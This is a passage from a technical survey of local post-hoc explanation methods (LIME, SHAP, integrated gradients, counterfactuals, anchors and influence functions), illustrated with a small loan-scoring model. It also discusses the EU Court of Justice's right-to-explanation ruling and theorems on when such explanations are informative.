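Some methods, which *Methods Overview* calls attribution methods, use such a table to explain a prediction as a sum of effects from all the features. Others use it to pick out the few features that would reverse the decision if changed, or that are enough to determine it.

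### Fitting a simple formula nearby

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which imitates a black box only in the surroundings of one input. It works as follows:

1. Describe the input by yes-or-no components that a person can follow. For a text these can be its words, and for an image, patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
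2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of components removed. A removed patch turns grey.
3. Run the black box on every copy.
4. Give each copy z a weight that falls with its distance D from the original: π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²).
5. Choose at most K components, and fit the linear formula g that minimises Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))².

The width σ determines how quickly the weights fall, and so how large the neighbourhood is. For the loan model, let D² be the number of changed features. Each further change then multiplies the weight by the same factor, and the fitted slopes depend on that factor:

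| Weight of a record with k changes | Steady income | Low debt | Long history | Formula's score for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for k = 0 or 1, otherwise 0 | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.1 | 0.5 |
| (1/3)ᵏ | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.1 | 0.525 |
| 1 for every k | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.1 | 0.6 |

As σ shrinks, LIME approaches the local formula in the first row, which was given with the definitions of the families. As σ grows, LIME approaches the additive global surrogate in the last row. A lender who reports a slope should therefore also report the width σ.

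LIME can expose faults in a model that an accuracy test misses. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted internet posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on new posts. In one explanation, the leading words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. People could see from this that the classifier would fail on posts from elsewhere, without having to understand the whole classifier.

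The choice of components limits what LIME can find. If a model calls photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, LIME cannot show this reason by selecting patches of the image. Computing time depends on the model. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction took under three seconds on a laptop for a collection of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes for a large image network.

### Dividing the score among the features

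Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide what a team earns among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use them in a method called SHAP. It starts from a base value, the score we would expect the model to give if we knew nothing about the applicant, and accounts for the difference between this value and the actual score.

For any set S of features, let v(S) be the average score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest vary as they do in some background data. Most models can't run on an incomplete record. As Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021) explain in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, a program therefore fills the gaps with values from randomly drawn records. With d features, the share of feature j is

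φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out j. The second bracket is what learning feature j adds once we know S. The first is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. So φⱼ is the average effect of learning j, taken over every order in which we could learn the applicant's features.

Take all eight combinations as the background, so that each feature is evenly split and independent of the others. The base value is then 0.45. Learning that the applicant has a long history adds 0.05 whenever it comes, but the effects of income and debt depend on which we learn first:

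| | Effect of learning "steady income" | Effect of learning "high debt" |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Debt first | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Average | +0.15 | −0.15 |

If we learn of the steady income first, the expected score rises a lot, because half of all people with a steady income also have low debt and earn the extra 0.4. Learning of the high debt then rules out that extra 0.4. If we learn of the debt first, the extra 0.4 is already ruled out, so the steady income raises the expected score by less. The shares add up to the applicant's score: 0.45 + 0.15 − 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.5.

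Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive shares that meet three conditions. The base value and the shares must sum to the model's score. A feature missing from the input must get a share of zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, that feature's share must not fall. The LIME formula with weights (1/3)ᵏ breaks the first condition because its base value and shares for the applicant sum to 0.525, which differs from the model's score.

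With different weights, the same regression can produce Shapley values. For three features, the formula must match the base value and the applicant's score exactly, and the six partly known records all get equal weight. This version, called Kernel SHAP, needs fewer model runs than earlier sampling methods for similar accuracy. This matters because the number of feature sets doubles with each added feature, reaching about a billion for 30 features.

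### Choosing whom to compare the applicant with

The proof of uniqueness assumes that the treatment of missing features has already been chosen, so a lender can't use it to decide which background to use. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) interprets the shares as answers to the question "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where E(f(x)) is the average score, and adds that there may be no real case with that score. Nobody in the loan example scores the average of 0.45, so the applicant may wonder why anyone would have expected it.

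Other backgrounds give other answers:

| Background | Base value | Steady income | High debt | Long history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight combinations | 0.45 | +0.15 | −0.15 | +0.05 |
| The six refused combinations | 0.317 | +0.2 | −0.067 | +0.05 |
| The two approved combinations | 0.85 | 0 | −0.4 | +0.05 |
| The highest-scoring combination | 0.9 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 0.5, apart from rounding. Against people who got loans, income accounts for none of the shortfall because they all have a steady income too, and debt accounts for all of it. The first row is also a weighted average of the next two. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves the general result that one can compute the shares against each background record separately and then average them.

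*The Explanation Game* (2019) argues that the person asking should choose the comparison deliberately, by first phrasing the question as "why this outcome and not that one?" The refused applicant presumably wants to know why other people got loans, which calls for the third row. The first row may be more useful to a specialist checking the model's overall behaviour.

*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) compared four backgrounds on house price data. A random sample, a set of representative records and the full training data gave very similar shares. The fourth background consisted of invented houses priced at the minimum in the data, and it made nearly every share positive. The paper suggests explaining applicants' results by comparing them with a "perfect candidate", as in the last row of the table, because people without technical training can easily picture one.

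*Do not explain without context* (2021) shows that a comparison group may differ little from the full dataset. In its example, a borrower had defaulted despite a middling score. Comparing this borrower with solvent customers gave much the same explanation as comparing them with everybody, because the data were unbalanced. The paper recommends comparing the borrower with customers who had not repaid instead.

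A background that doesn't suit the question can also mislead people about what to improve. Suppose someone's income is above the average for all applicants but below the average for approved ones. Compared with all applicants, the income gets a favourable share, even though a higher income might win the loan. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) describes this problem and proposes a background of nearby cases that get the other decision.

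Another choice arises when features are correlated. In the clientele where low debt and a long credit history always coincide, drawing debt at random creates applicants who don't exist. If the program instead draws debt to match the known history, a long history implies low debt, so the explanation credits history with debt's effect on the score. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) treats the two methods as answers to different questions. Independent draws are suited to explaining the model alone, and matched draws to explaining the wider system, where impossible combinations could cause trouble.

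### Gradients along a path

For a neural network, an engineer can use input gradients as the slopes, without making altered copies. Suppose A, B and C could take any value between 0 and 1. The loan formula's gradients are then 0.2 + 0.4B for income, 0.4A for debt and 0.1 for history. For the refused applicant, these are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, the same slopes as in LIME's narrowest fit.

Engineers often multiply each gradient by the feature's value to get a contribution. High debt then contributes nothing, because B is 0. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) describe another problem in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. If a function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that, its gradient at x = 2 is zero, although the whole output is due to x. Similarly, if a credit model's score stops rising with income above some ceiling, explanations for the best-paid applicants would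 list income as irrelevant.

Their method, integrated gradients, picks a baseline input x′ and adds up the gradients along the straight line from x′ to the actual input x:

IGⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xⱼ dα

Here F is the network, and α runs from 0 at the baseline x′ to 1 at the input x. The attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′). For images, the baseline can be all black. Evaluating the gradient at 20 to 300 points is enough to approximate the integral.

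For the loan, a baseline with every feature at 0.5 scores 0.45. From this baseline to the applicant's record, A rises from 0.5 to 1 and B falls from 0.5 to 0. The gradient for debt, 0.4A, averages 0.3 along the line, and B changes by −0.5, so debt gets −0.15. Income gets +0.15 and history +0.05. If the baseline were instead the record 000, which scores 0.2, income would get 0.2, history 0.1, and debt 0, because both records have high debt.

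With the halfway baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values agree exactly on the loan formula, but they can differ on other formulas. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, which are both 0 at the baseline and are actually 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give the first input all the credit, since it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the actual values. Shapley values give each input half, since raising either one alone from the baseline leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one of these answers to the other is somewhat subjective.

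They also argued that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. Other researchers have since found counterexamples to the method's uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved that the method is unique under other sets of conditions in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). Such proofs help a lender choose a method only if the lender has a reason to want the conditions they assume.

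### Why debt gets three different numbers

Debt has now received +0.4, −0.15 and +0.2. All three are correct, because they answer different questions:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How much would low debt raise this applicant's score? | +0.4 |
| How much does high debt move this applicant away from the average score? | −0.15 |
| How much does low debt raise scores on average over everyone? | +0.2 |

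The signs differ because the first and third questions are about moving to low debt, while the second is about having high debt. The sizes are also consistent. Compared with low debt, high debt lowers the prediction by 0.4 if we already know that the applicant has a steady income, and by 0.2 if we don't. The Shapley value averages these reductions to 0.3, then halves the result to give −0.15, because half of the background population also has high debt and comparing the applicant with those people shows no reduction.

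If the lender passed on the third answer as advice, the applicant would expect low debt to raise their score to 0.7, when it would raise it to 0.9. If the applicant read −0.15 as the amount they could recover by clearing the debt, they would expect 0.65. Both expected scores are high enough for approval here, but with a threshold of 0.75 they would have discouraged an applicant who could succeed.

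### The smallest change that reverses the decision

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes telling people what would have had to be different for them to get another decision. In its example, a lender rejects an applicant who earns £30,000 and tells them that £45,000 would have been enough. This can help a person understand the decision, contest it or do better next time, and the lender doesn't have to explain how the model works internally.

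To find a counterfactual x′ for an input x, the program solves

minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term pulls the model's output toward the target score y′, and the distance d keeps x′ close to the original. In practice, the program solves for x′ with one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. It starts from several random points in case the search gets stuck.

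They suggest measuring distance by dividing the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (how far people typically are from the median) and adding up the results. A change of £1,000 then counts for less where incomes vary widely. Adding absolute changes also tends to produce explanations that alter only a few features, whereas adding squared changes favours many small adjustments.

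In the loan example, every feature has the same spread, so the nearest counterfactual is the one with the fewest changes. Changing only the debt from high to low raises the score to 0.9, which is enough for approval. The other two single changes lower the score. The lender can tell the applicant, "We refused your application because you have high debt. With low debt and everything else the same, you would have scored 0.9 and received the loan."

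With a target of 0.55, a program that treats B as an ordinary number would stop at B = 0.125, which describes no possible applicant. Wachter and colleagues had this problem when they explained a small neural network that predicts law students' grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. Race was 0 or 1 in the data, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. They then ran the search once with race set to 0 and once with it set to 1, and kept the closer result.

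The choice of distance mattered as much. With plain squared distances, the search returned grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4, because grades have a much narrower range than exam scores and changing them added little to the distance. With the suggested distance, the search left the grades unchanged. For one black student, the explanation was that they would have an average predicted score if their exam result were 33.5 and they were white.

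That is direct evidence that the network's prediction for this student depended on race. But a counterfactual reveals only some of the facts a decision depends on, so race could still have affected the prediction for someone whose counterfactual doesn't mention it. The loan counterfactual, for example, doesn't mention income, but the applicant would still be refused with low debt if they lost their steady income. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several counterfactuals where possible, since people differ in what they can change.

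### Facts that settle the decision

An anchor explains a prediction by a rule that the input satisfies and that nearly always leads to the same decision. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, define its coverage as the share of people who satisfy the rule, and its precision as the share of those who get the same decision. These are the candidates for the refused applicant that use at most two facts and leave out combinations with high debt:

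| Rule | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 100% | 75% |
| Steady income | 50% | 50% |
| Long credit history | 50% | 75% |
| Steady income and long history | 25% | 50% |
| High debt | 50% | 100% |

High debt alone guarantees refusal. Adding another fact to that rule would reduce its coverage without improving its precision.

A sufficient reason is a stricter idea from the study of explanations with formal guarantees. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) describes it as a minimal set of the person's facts that fixes the prediction whatever the other facts are. For the refused applicant, this is again high debt. Reading off the applicant's path through a decision tree gives a slightly longer answer. The tree for the loan model tests income first, so the path is "steady income and high debt", although income makes no difference once debt is high.

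Anchors and sufficient reasons can differ, because an anchor's precision depends on which applicants exist. If low debt and a long credit history always go together, everyone with a short history has high debt and the model refuses them, so "short credit history" is an anchor with 100% precision. But it isn't a sufficient reason, because the model would approve someone with a steady income, low debt and a short history if such a person applied.

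For our applicant, the sufficient reason and the counterfactual involve the same fact. They differ for a second applicant, who has neither a steady income nor low debt. Either problem alone guarantees refusal, so there are two sufficient reasons. If the lender mentions only the debt, the second applicant might pay it off and be refused again. The counterfactual includes both changes, because both are needed to get the loan.

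### Tracing the score to past borrowers

All the explanations so far treat the model as fixed. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask which training records led to a prediction. For each past borrower, they ask how the applicant's result would change if the lender had trained the model without that borrower's record.

Retraining once for every borrower would usually take far too long. An influence function estimates the effect by calculating what happens when one record z counts very slightly more:

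I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the error on one record, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The rightmost term, ∇L(z), measures how the error on the past borrower's record changes with the parameters. H describes how sharply the average error curves as the parameters change, and its inverse converts ∇L(z) into a shift in the parameters, which is larger in directions where the average error curves less. The first gradient converts that shift into a change in the error on the test case. With n training records, removing z changes that error by about −I/n. To explain a score, one can replace the gradient of the test error with the gradient of the score.

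Suppose the lender fitted the four numbers in the loan formula to 800 past borrowers, 100 for each combination, by minimising the squared error. Removing one of them would change the refused applicant's score as follows:

| Past borrower | Outcome | Change in the applicant's score |
|---|---|---|
| Same record as the applicant | repaid | −0.0031 |
| Same record as the applicant | defaulted | +0.0031 |
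| Same, but with a short history | defaulted | +0.0015 |
| Same, but with low debt | defaulted | +0.0011 |
| Same, but with low debt and a short history | defaulted | −0.0010 |

Borrowers with the same record matter most, as expected. Less obviously, the default by the borrower in the last row helped the applicant, because it made short histories look riskier and so made long ones look better. A list of similar past cases would not show this effect. Koh and Liang found a comparable effect with handwritten digits, where some training images of a 7 made the model less confident that another 7 was a 7.

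*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) applies the method to text and gives a positive score to a record if removing it would lower the model's confidence in the prediction. By that convention, the defaulters whose records match the applicant's have positive influence on the refusal.

Koh and Liang checked their estimates by removing training images and retraining. In a simple digit classifier, the predicted and actual changes matched closely for the 500 images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified digit. The theory assumes that training has found the best parameters and that the error curves smoothly upward around them. This is often untrue of neural networks, but they report that the estimates can still be informative in such cases.

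### What the Court of Justice requires

Wachter and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no legally binding right to explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the case about the €10 phone contract, the Court of Justice found one in Article 15(1)(h), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The court called it "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and its result. The right's main purpose is to let people give their view of a decision and contest it.

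The court ruled that a firm has to explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, so that they can understand which of their data it used. It ruled out both a bare formula and a description of every step in the calculation. The Viennese court that referred the case had consulted an expert, who wanted the firm to disclose the formula, the value given to each of the customer's details, and the ranges within which different details are treated the same.

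The Court of Justice comes closest to describing a particular method in a passage on profiling. It says that the Viennese court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the customer how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. Its press release, which is not binding, likewise says that this "could in particular be appropriate". Neither text requires every lender to provide counterfactuals, and both allow other forms of explanation.

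Of the answers in this section, the counterfactual comes closest to that wording, because it describes a variation in the applicant's own data and the different result. The three one-feature changes, with their scores, would do almost as well. A Shapley share of −0.15 fits less well, because it describes the distance from an average the applicant may not know about. *Methods Overview* gives another reason to prefer counterfactuals for justifying a decision. They report what the model itself predicts, while LIME and SHAP are a kind of model built on top of it.

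Influence functions fit the wording least well because they explain a prediction by tracing it to other people's data. If an explanation would reveal that data, the procedure for trade secrets also applies.

A counterfactual alone may not satisfy the general duty, because "with low debt you would have received the loan" omits that the lender used income and credit history as well as debt. A fuller answer would list all three factors, add that nobody with high debt gets a loan, and then give the counterfactual. This would take two or three sentences, all true of the model that made the decision.

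The words "actually applied" matter because the explanation a customer receives may not match the decision. Dun & Bradstreet had told the customer that it gave certain social and demographic details equal weight. According to the Viennese court, the information she received suggested that she was creditworthy, but the phone company had refused her. The Court of Justice held that if there was a discrepancy, the firm had to explain it. A lender would be in a similar position if it sent the refused applicant the additive surrogate, which approves them.

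## What a local explanation tells you about the model

Suppose an applicant learns that the model would have approved their loan if their debt had been low. They may expect approval even if they clear slightly less of the debt, or if their income changes a little before they reapply. These expectations are about how the model treats other records, and whether a local explanation supports them depends on what else the applicant knows about the model.

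### Which models an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues treat an explanation as a way of narrowing down the models that a person still thinks possible. Let F be the set of functions that the lender might be using, as far as the applicant knows. The real model is f and the applicant's record is x. Learning the score leaves

F₀ = {g in F : g(x) = f(x)}

and learning the explanation as well leaves

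F₁ = {g in F₀ : g would receive the same explanation at x}

To test whether the explanation is informative, we draw a random sample of other people and list every combination of scores that functions in F₀ could give them, then do the same for F₁. The explanation is informative if, for a large enough sample, there is some chance that F₁ lacks a combination that F₀ allows. If F₁ allows every combination that F₀ does, the applicant has learned nothing about how the model treats these people.

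Some explanations don't meet even this weak requirement. A lender that explains a score by repeating it is perfectly faithful but rules out nothing. Ruling out a few functions isn't enough either. A decision tree's output is constant between its cut-offs, so its gradient is nearly always zero. Learning that the gradient is zero for an applicant excludes only trees with a cut-off exactly at the applicant's own values, and moving such a cut-off slightly would give a permitted tree with the same scores for everyone in the sample.

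In the loan example, the counterfactual passes because it rules out every model that scores the record 111 below 0.55, and one applicant in eight has that record. It passes so easily because there are only eight possible records. Real lenders measure debt and income in euros, and the theorems concern such features.

### Two models with the same gradient

Suppose the features are continuous and the model could be any smooth function. The applicant learns the gradient at their own record. Now take any other smooth function g that gives the applicant the right score, however strange its scores are elsewhere. The gradient can't rule out g's behaviour on a sample, because someone could build the following function:

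1. Find the person in the sample who is nearest to the applicant, and call the distance r. With continuous features, nobody matches the applicant exactly, so r is above zero.
2. Within a distance of r/2 from the applicant, copy the real model f.
3. At a distance of r or more, copy g.
4. Join the two smoothly in between.

The new function has f's score and gradient at the applicant's record, and g's scores for everyone in the sample. A larger sample only makes r smaller. Explaining more decisions doesn't help either, since the same construction works with a small patch around the record of each person whose decision the lender explained.

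Limiting how steep the model can be is not enough to prevent this. Günther and colleagues show that a tiny ripple can supply the required gradient. The ripple sin(kat)/k, where t is the distance from the applicant's record, has slope a at that record and never rises above 1/k. With k = 1,000 and a = 0.4, it changes the slope at the record by 0.4 but no score by more than 0.001. Its slope swings from 0.4 to −0.4 within a distance of 0.008, so excluding such ripples also requires a limit on curvature, which is how fast the slope changes.

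If the slope changes by at most β per unit of distance, a gradient does say something about other records. For a change of size d in a feature with slope s,

f after the change ≥ f(x) + sd − βd²/2

For the refused applicant, the slope for low debt is 0.4, and going from high debt to low debt is a change of 1. The new score is therefore at least 0.9 − β/2. If the lender can promise that β is no more than 0.7, low debt guarantees the loan. If β could be 1, the score with low debt might be as low as 0.4. The actual score is 0.9 because the loan formula is a straight line in debt, but the applicant can't learn that from the gradient alone.

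### SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

The other explanations follow much the same pattern, with two exceptions:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any smooth function, even with limited slopes | slopes and curvature both have limits |
| SHAP | any decision tree | the tree's depth has a limit |
| Anchor with exceptions | any decision tree | the tree's depth has a limit |
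| Anchor without exceptions | | the model is any decision tree |
| Counterfactual, perhaps not the nearest | any smooth function or decision tree | the tree's depth has a limit, or the score can change only so fast and the lender reports the counterfactual's score |
| Nearest counterfactual | | the model is any smooth function or decision tree |

Shapley shares depend on the model's average score and on its scores for people who share at least one feature value with the applicant. If the features are continuous, a random sample contains no such people. A tree with unlimited questions can put each person in the sample at a separate, tiny end point, give them any score, and still produce the same shares. A tree three questions deep has only eight end points, so the scores it gives the sample limit what the shares can be.

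The result holds even for additive models, for which SHAP ought to work best. In these models, each feature's share is the height of its curve at the applicant's value minus the curve's average height. But if the curve can have any number of steps, you can't infer anything about its height at a debt of €19,999 from its height at €20,000.

Counterfactuals have a similar weakness. Suppose the refused applicant owes €20,000, and the lender says it would have approved the loan if they had owed €5,000. An unrestricted model could approve at exactly €5,000 and refuse at €4,999. If the lender can show that the €5,000 record is the nearest one with a different decision, the applicant learns that every smaller change would fail, but not what would happen at €4,999. Günther and colleagues add that the search methods used in practice don't guarantee finding the nearest counterfactual.

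A limit on how fast the score can change (a Lipschitz bound) is more useful here. Suppose the lender promises that the score never moves by more than 0.01 per €1,000 of debt, and reports a score of 0.60 at €5,000. The score is then at least 0.55, the approval threshold, for any debt up to €10,000, so the applicant would be approved at any of those debts if nothing else changed. If the reported score were 0.551, the same limit would guarantee approval only for debts within €100 of €5,000, so the lender has to report the score as well as the limit.

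Anchors show how strict the definition is. If a lender says that it refuses 99% of people with high debt, this counts as uninformative, because for any ten such people, some possible tree approves all ten and still refuses 99% of people with high debt overall. But if the model is already fixed and we draw ten people with high debt at random, the chance that it refuses them all is about 90%. An anchor with exceptions can therefore support a good prediction, but not a certain one. Günther and colleagues count only what a person can safely exclude, and leave arguments from probability to future research. An anchor without exceptions, such as "nobody with high debt gets a loan", is informative under their definition.

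### Borrowing a restriction from the other families

When engineers replace a model or steer its training, they impose the kind of limits that make local explanations informative. A short decision tree has limited depth by construction, and ExpO discourages curvature by penalising a network wherever straight-line formulas fit it badly. These methods can make explanations of single predictions more informative, although engineers usually see them as alternatives to such explanations.

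A penalty doesn't guarantee a limit, though. ExpO reduces the average misfit around the training records and could leave a sharp bend near one applicant. The tree penalty shortens only a tree that imitates the network. The theorems apply only if the lender knows that the limit holds and tells the applicant. Günther and colleagues also prove that a gradient is informative if it is known to be stable around the applicant's record. A lender might find this stability easier to establish than a limit for the whole model.

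They conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations for everyone only if it is already simple. This resembles Rudin's case for replacement, except that a "simple" model here need not be readable. If the model is a tree three questions deep, the lender may as well print the tree instead of explaining each decision. But a network with limited slopes and curvature also counts as simple, and it could have thousands of parameters that nobody can follow, so local explanations of it would be worth having.

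### Attributions and guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines specific uses of an attribution. One is recourse, which here means working out whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better score. Another is checking whether the model is sensitive to a feature it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. First, the attributions must add up to the difference between the score and its average over the background data. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution must depend only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

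Suppose someone uses such an attribution to decide between two hypotheses about the model, for instance that more income raises the score or that it lowers it. Let the sensitivity be the chance of recognising the second hypothesis when it is true, and the specificity the chance of recognising the first, each for the least favourable model. If the set of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks, then

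specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule based on the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing.

In a model with one feature, for example, the attribution must equal the score minus the average score. If the average is 0.45, someone with a score of 0.5 gets an attribution of +0.05 whether more of the feature would raise their score or lower it. An attribution of zero can mislead in the same way. When the refused applicant is compared with people who got loans, their steady income has a Shapley share of zero, yet losing it would cut their score from 0.5 to 0.3. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry requirements had no effect on the survival results.

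The failures also occur in models that were not designed to produce them. They prove that, given a suitable background, the attribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of curves of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve. They also trained ordinary networks on five tables, including one on credit approval, and on three image collections. To find the right answers, they varied one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and watched the output.

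SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, presumably because the questions were about small changes to the input and these methods describe only how the model behaves near that input. On images, every method was close to random guessing, but each question was about a single pixel, and people rarely want to know about just one pixel.

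Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what you want to know and then running the model to find out. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and an auditor wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by 1%. Their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting this after five runs for one feature. For ten features together, it takes about 20,000 runs to pass 90%, because the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. The method depends on the assumed limit on how fast the output can change, but the same assumption would not make SHAP reliable.

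*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that attributions to single features can fail for much simpler functions, with just one group of correlated features. It proposes attributions to groups instead. In the loan formula, the term 0.4AB would then go to income and debt jointly, so nobody would have to decide how to split it.

### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use local explanations at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. To compare explanations, the data scientists looked mainly at the top features, their order and their signs, because they did not expect the numbers to match.

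The researchers then compared every pair of six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. On a network trained to predict COMPAS risk categories from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. On a classifier of news sentences, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words in the same positions. On photographs, LIME and SHAP, which both scored patches of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90. But integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

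Some of this disagreement is only apparent. On the COMPAS data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with gradients multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures what a small change in an input would do, while the second measures how much the input's present value contributes. Debt had the values +0.4 and −0.15 in the loan example for the same reason, and both were correct. One data scientist described a bankruptcy that counted towards a refusal in one explanation and against it in another. He or she called this a clear disagreement, but the two methods may have been measuring different things.

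When explanations of the same prediction conflict, someone who has to act on one must choose between them. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose SHAP in 67% of the cases where it was an option, and gradient times input in 7%. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better. Choosing by intuition is risky because the explanation that looks wrong may be the one that reveals a fault in the model. A doctor who preferred explanations in which asthma raises the risk of death would have missed the problem in the pneumonia model, which had learned that asthma lowers that risk.

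Some researchers use training to reduce the conflict between explanation methods. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between the methods part of the model's training objective, which is a form of steering. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) leaves the model unchanged and trains a second network to produce explanations that do well on ten measures of faithfulness, since those measures often conflict too. This network had the best overall scores on 12 tasks. Once trained, it produces explanations without using the model, so if the lender updated the model, the explanations would stay the same until someone retrained the network.

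### Replacing the model with random numbers

An explanation that stays the same whatever the model does can't help anyone find the model's faults. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly matter to an image classifier, change when the model does. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and drew the maps again. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should look different from those of one trained on the correct labels.

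Plain gradient maps changed in both tests, and so did maps from GradCAM, which highlights regions using the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network, produced the same maps even after every layer was random. These maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model.

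Integrated gradients fell in between. The signs of the attributions lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but a person could still make out the bird in the picture. This is because the method roughly multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, so dark pixels get attributions near zero and the image stays visible whatever the gradients are. For the same reason, gradient times input would give the refused applicant's high debt a contribution of zero under any model.

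*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of the original test depend on the images. When a picture contains one object on a plain background, a map can highlight little besides that object. On pictures built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label, both guided backpropagation and plain gradients passed. So failing the original test doesn't prove that a method's maps never depend on the model, though it does show that the maps were no use for checking the model on those images.

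The test can expose a map that ignores the model, but passing it doesn't confirm that the map is right. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new image classifier, found that its maps changed a great deal, and took this to suggest that the model uses the highlighted regions. But a random pattern generated from the network's parameters would change just as much.

### What people can do with an explanation

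An informative explanation helps only if people can extract the information. *Evaluating Explainable AI* found clear evidence that two methods helped people predict a model's output, each in only one setting. LIME helped with tables of data, and a method that compares the input with typical examples helped when people had to predict the effect of altering an input. The theorems can't be used to predict which explanations will help people, because they show that the information exists but not how to find it.

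A defender of local explanations can object that the theorems allow for models no lender would deliberately train, such as one that approves an applicant with a debt of €5,000 and refuses one with €4,999. Training on noisy data also tends to smooth out such jumps. This objection is fair against the proofs, which need only one awkward function in a large set, but weaker against the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, who used ordinary networks and still found SHAP close to guessing. Random forests, which average many deep trees, can also have very jagged boundaries between approval and refusal. A lender that believes its model is smooth can measure how fast the score changes around real applicants and report the result.

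How reliable an explanation needs to be depends on who uses it. When LIME highlighted the word "Posting" for the classifier of internet posts, an engineer could check by deleting the word and running the classifier again. A wrong explanation would have wasted a few minutes. Günther and colleagues accept local explanations as a useful heuristic for debugging and exploring data, and object mainly when people expect reliable conclusions from them. The refused applicant can't run the model to check the explanation in the letter, and may spend years paying off a debt because of it.

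Leonelli (2026) goes further in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* and argues that nobody can properly contest a decision through an explanation produced afterwards, because they would be challenging an approximation made by a different system. This is true of an additive surrogate, and of a LIME formula that doesn't reproduce the applicant's own score. It isn't true of a counterfactual, because a court can check the claim that low debt leads to a score of 0.9 by having the lender run the model once.

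The court may need to do so, because a lender acting in bad faith can make its explanations look harmless. But the theorems don't depend on bad faith, and an honest lender with an unrestricted model has the same problem. It could still tell the refused applicant things that hold without any assumption about the model, such as the score they would get with low debt, or that nobody with high debt gets a loan. When there are only eight possible records, a few runs of the model confirm the second statement. But when debt and income are in euros, no number of runs is enough unless the lender also knows something about the model's form.

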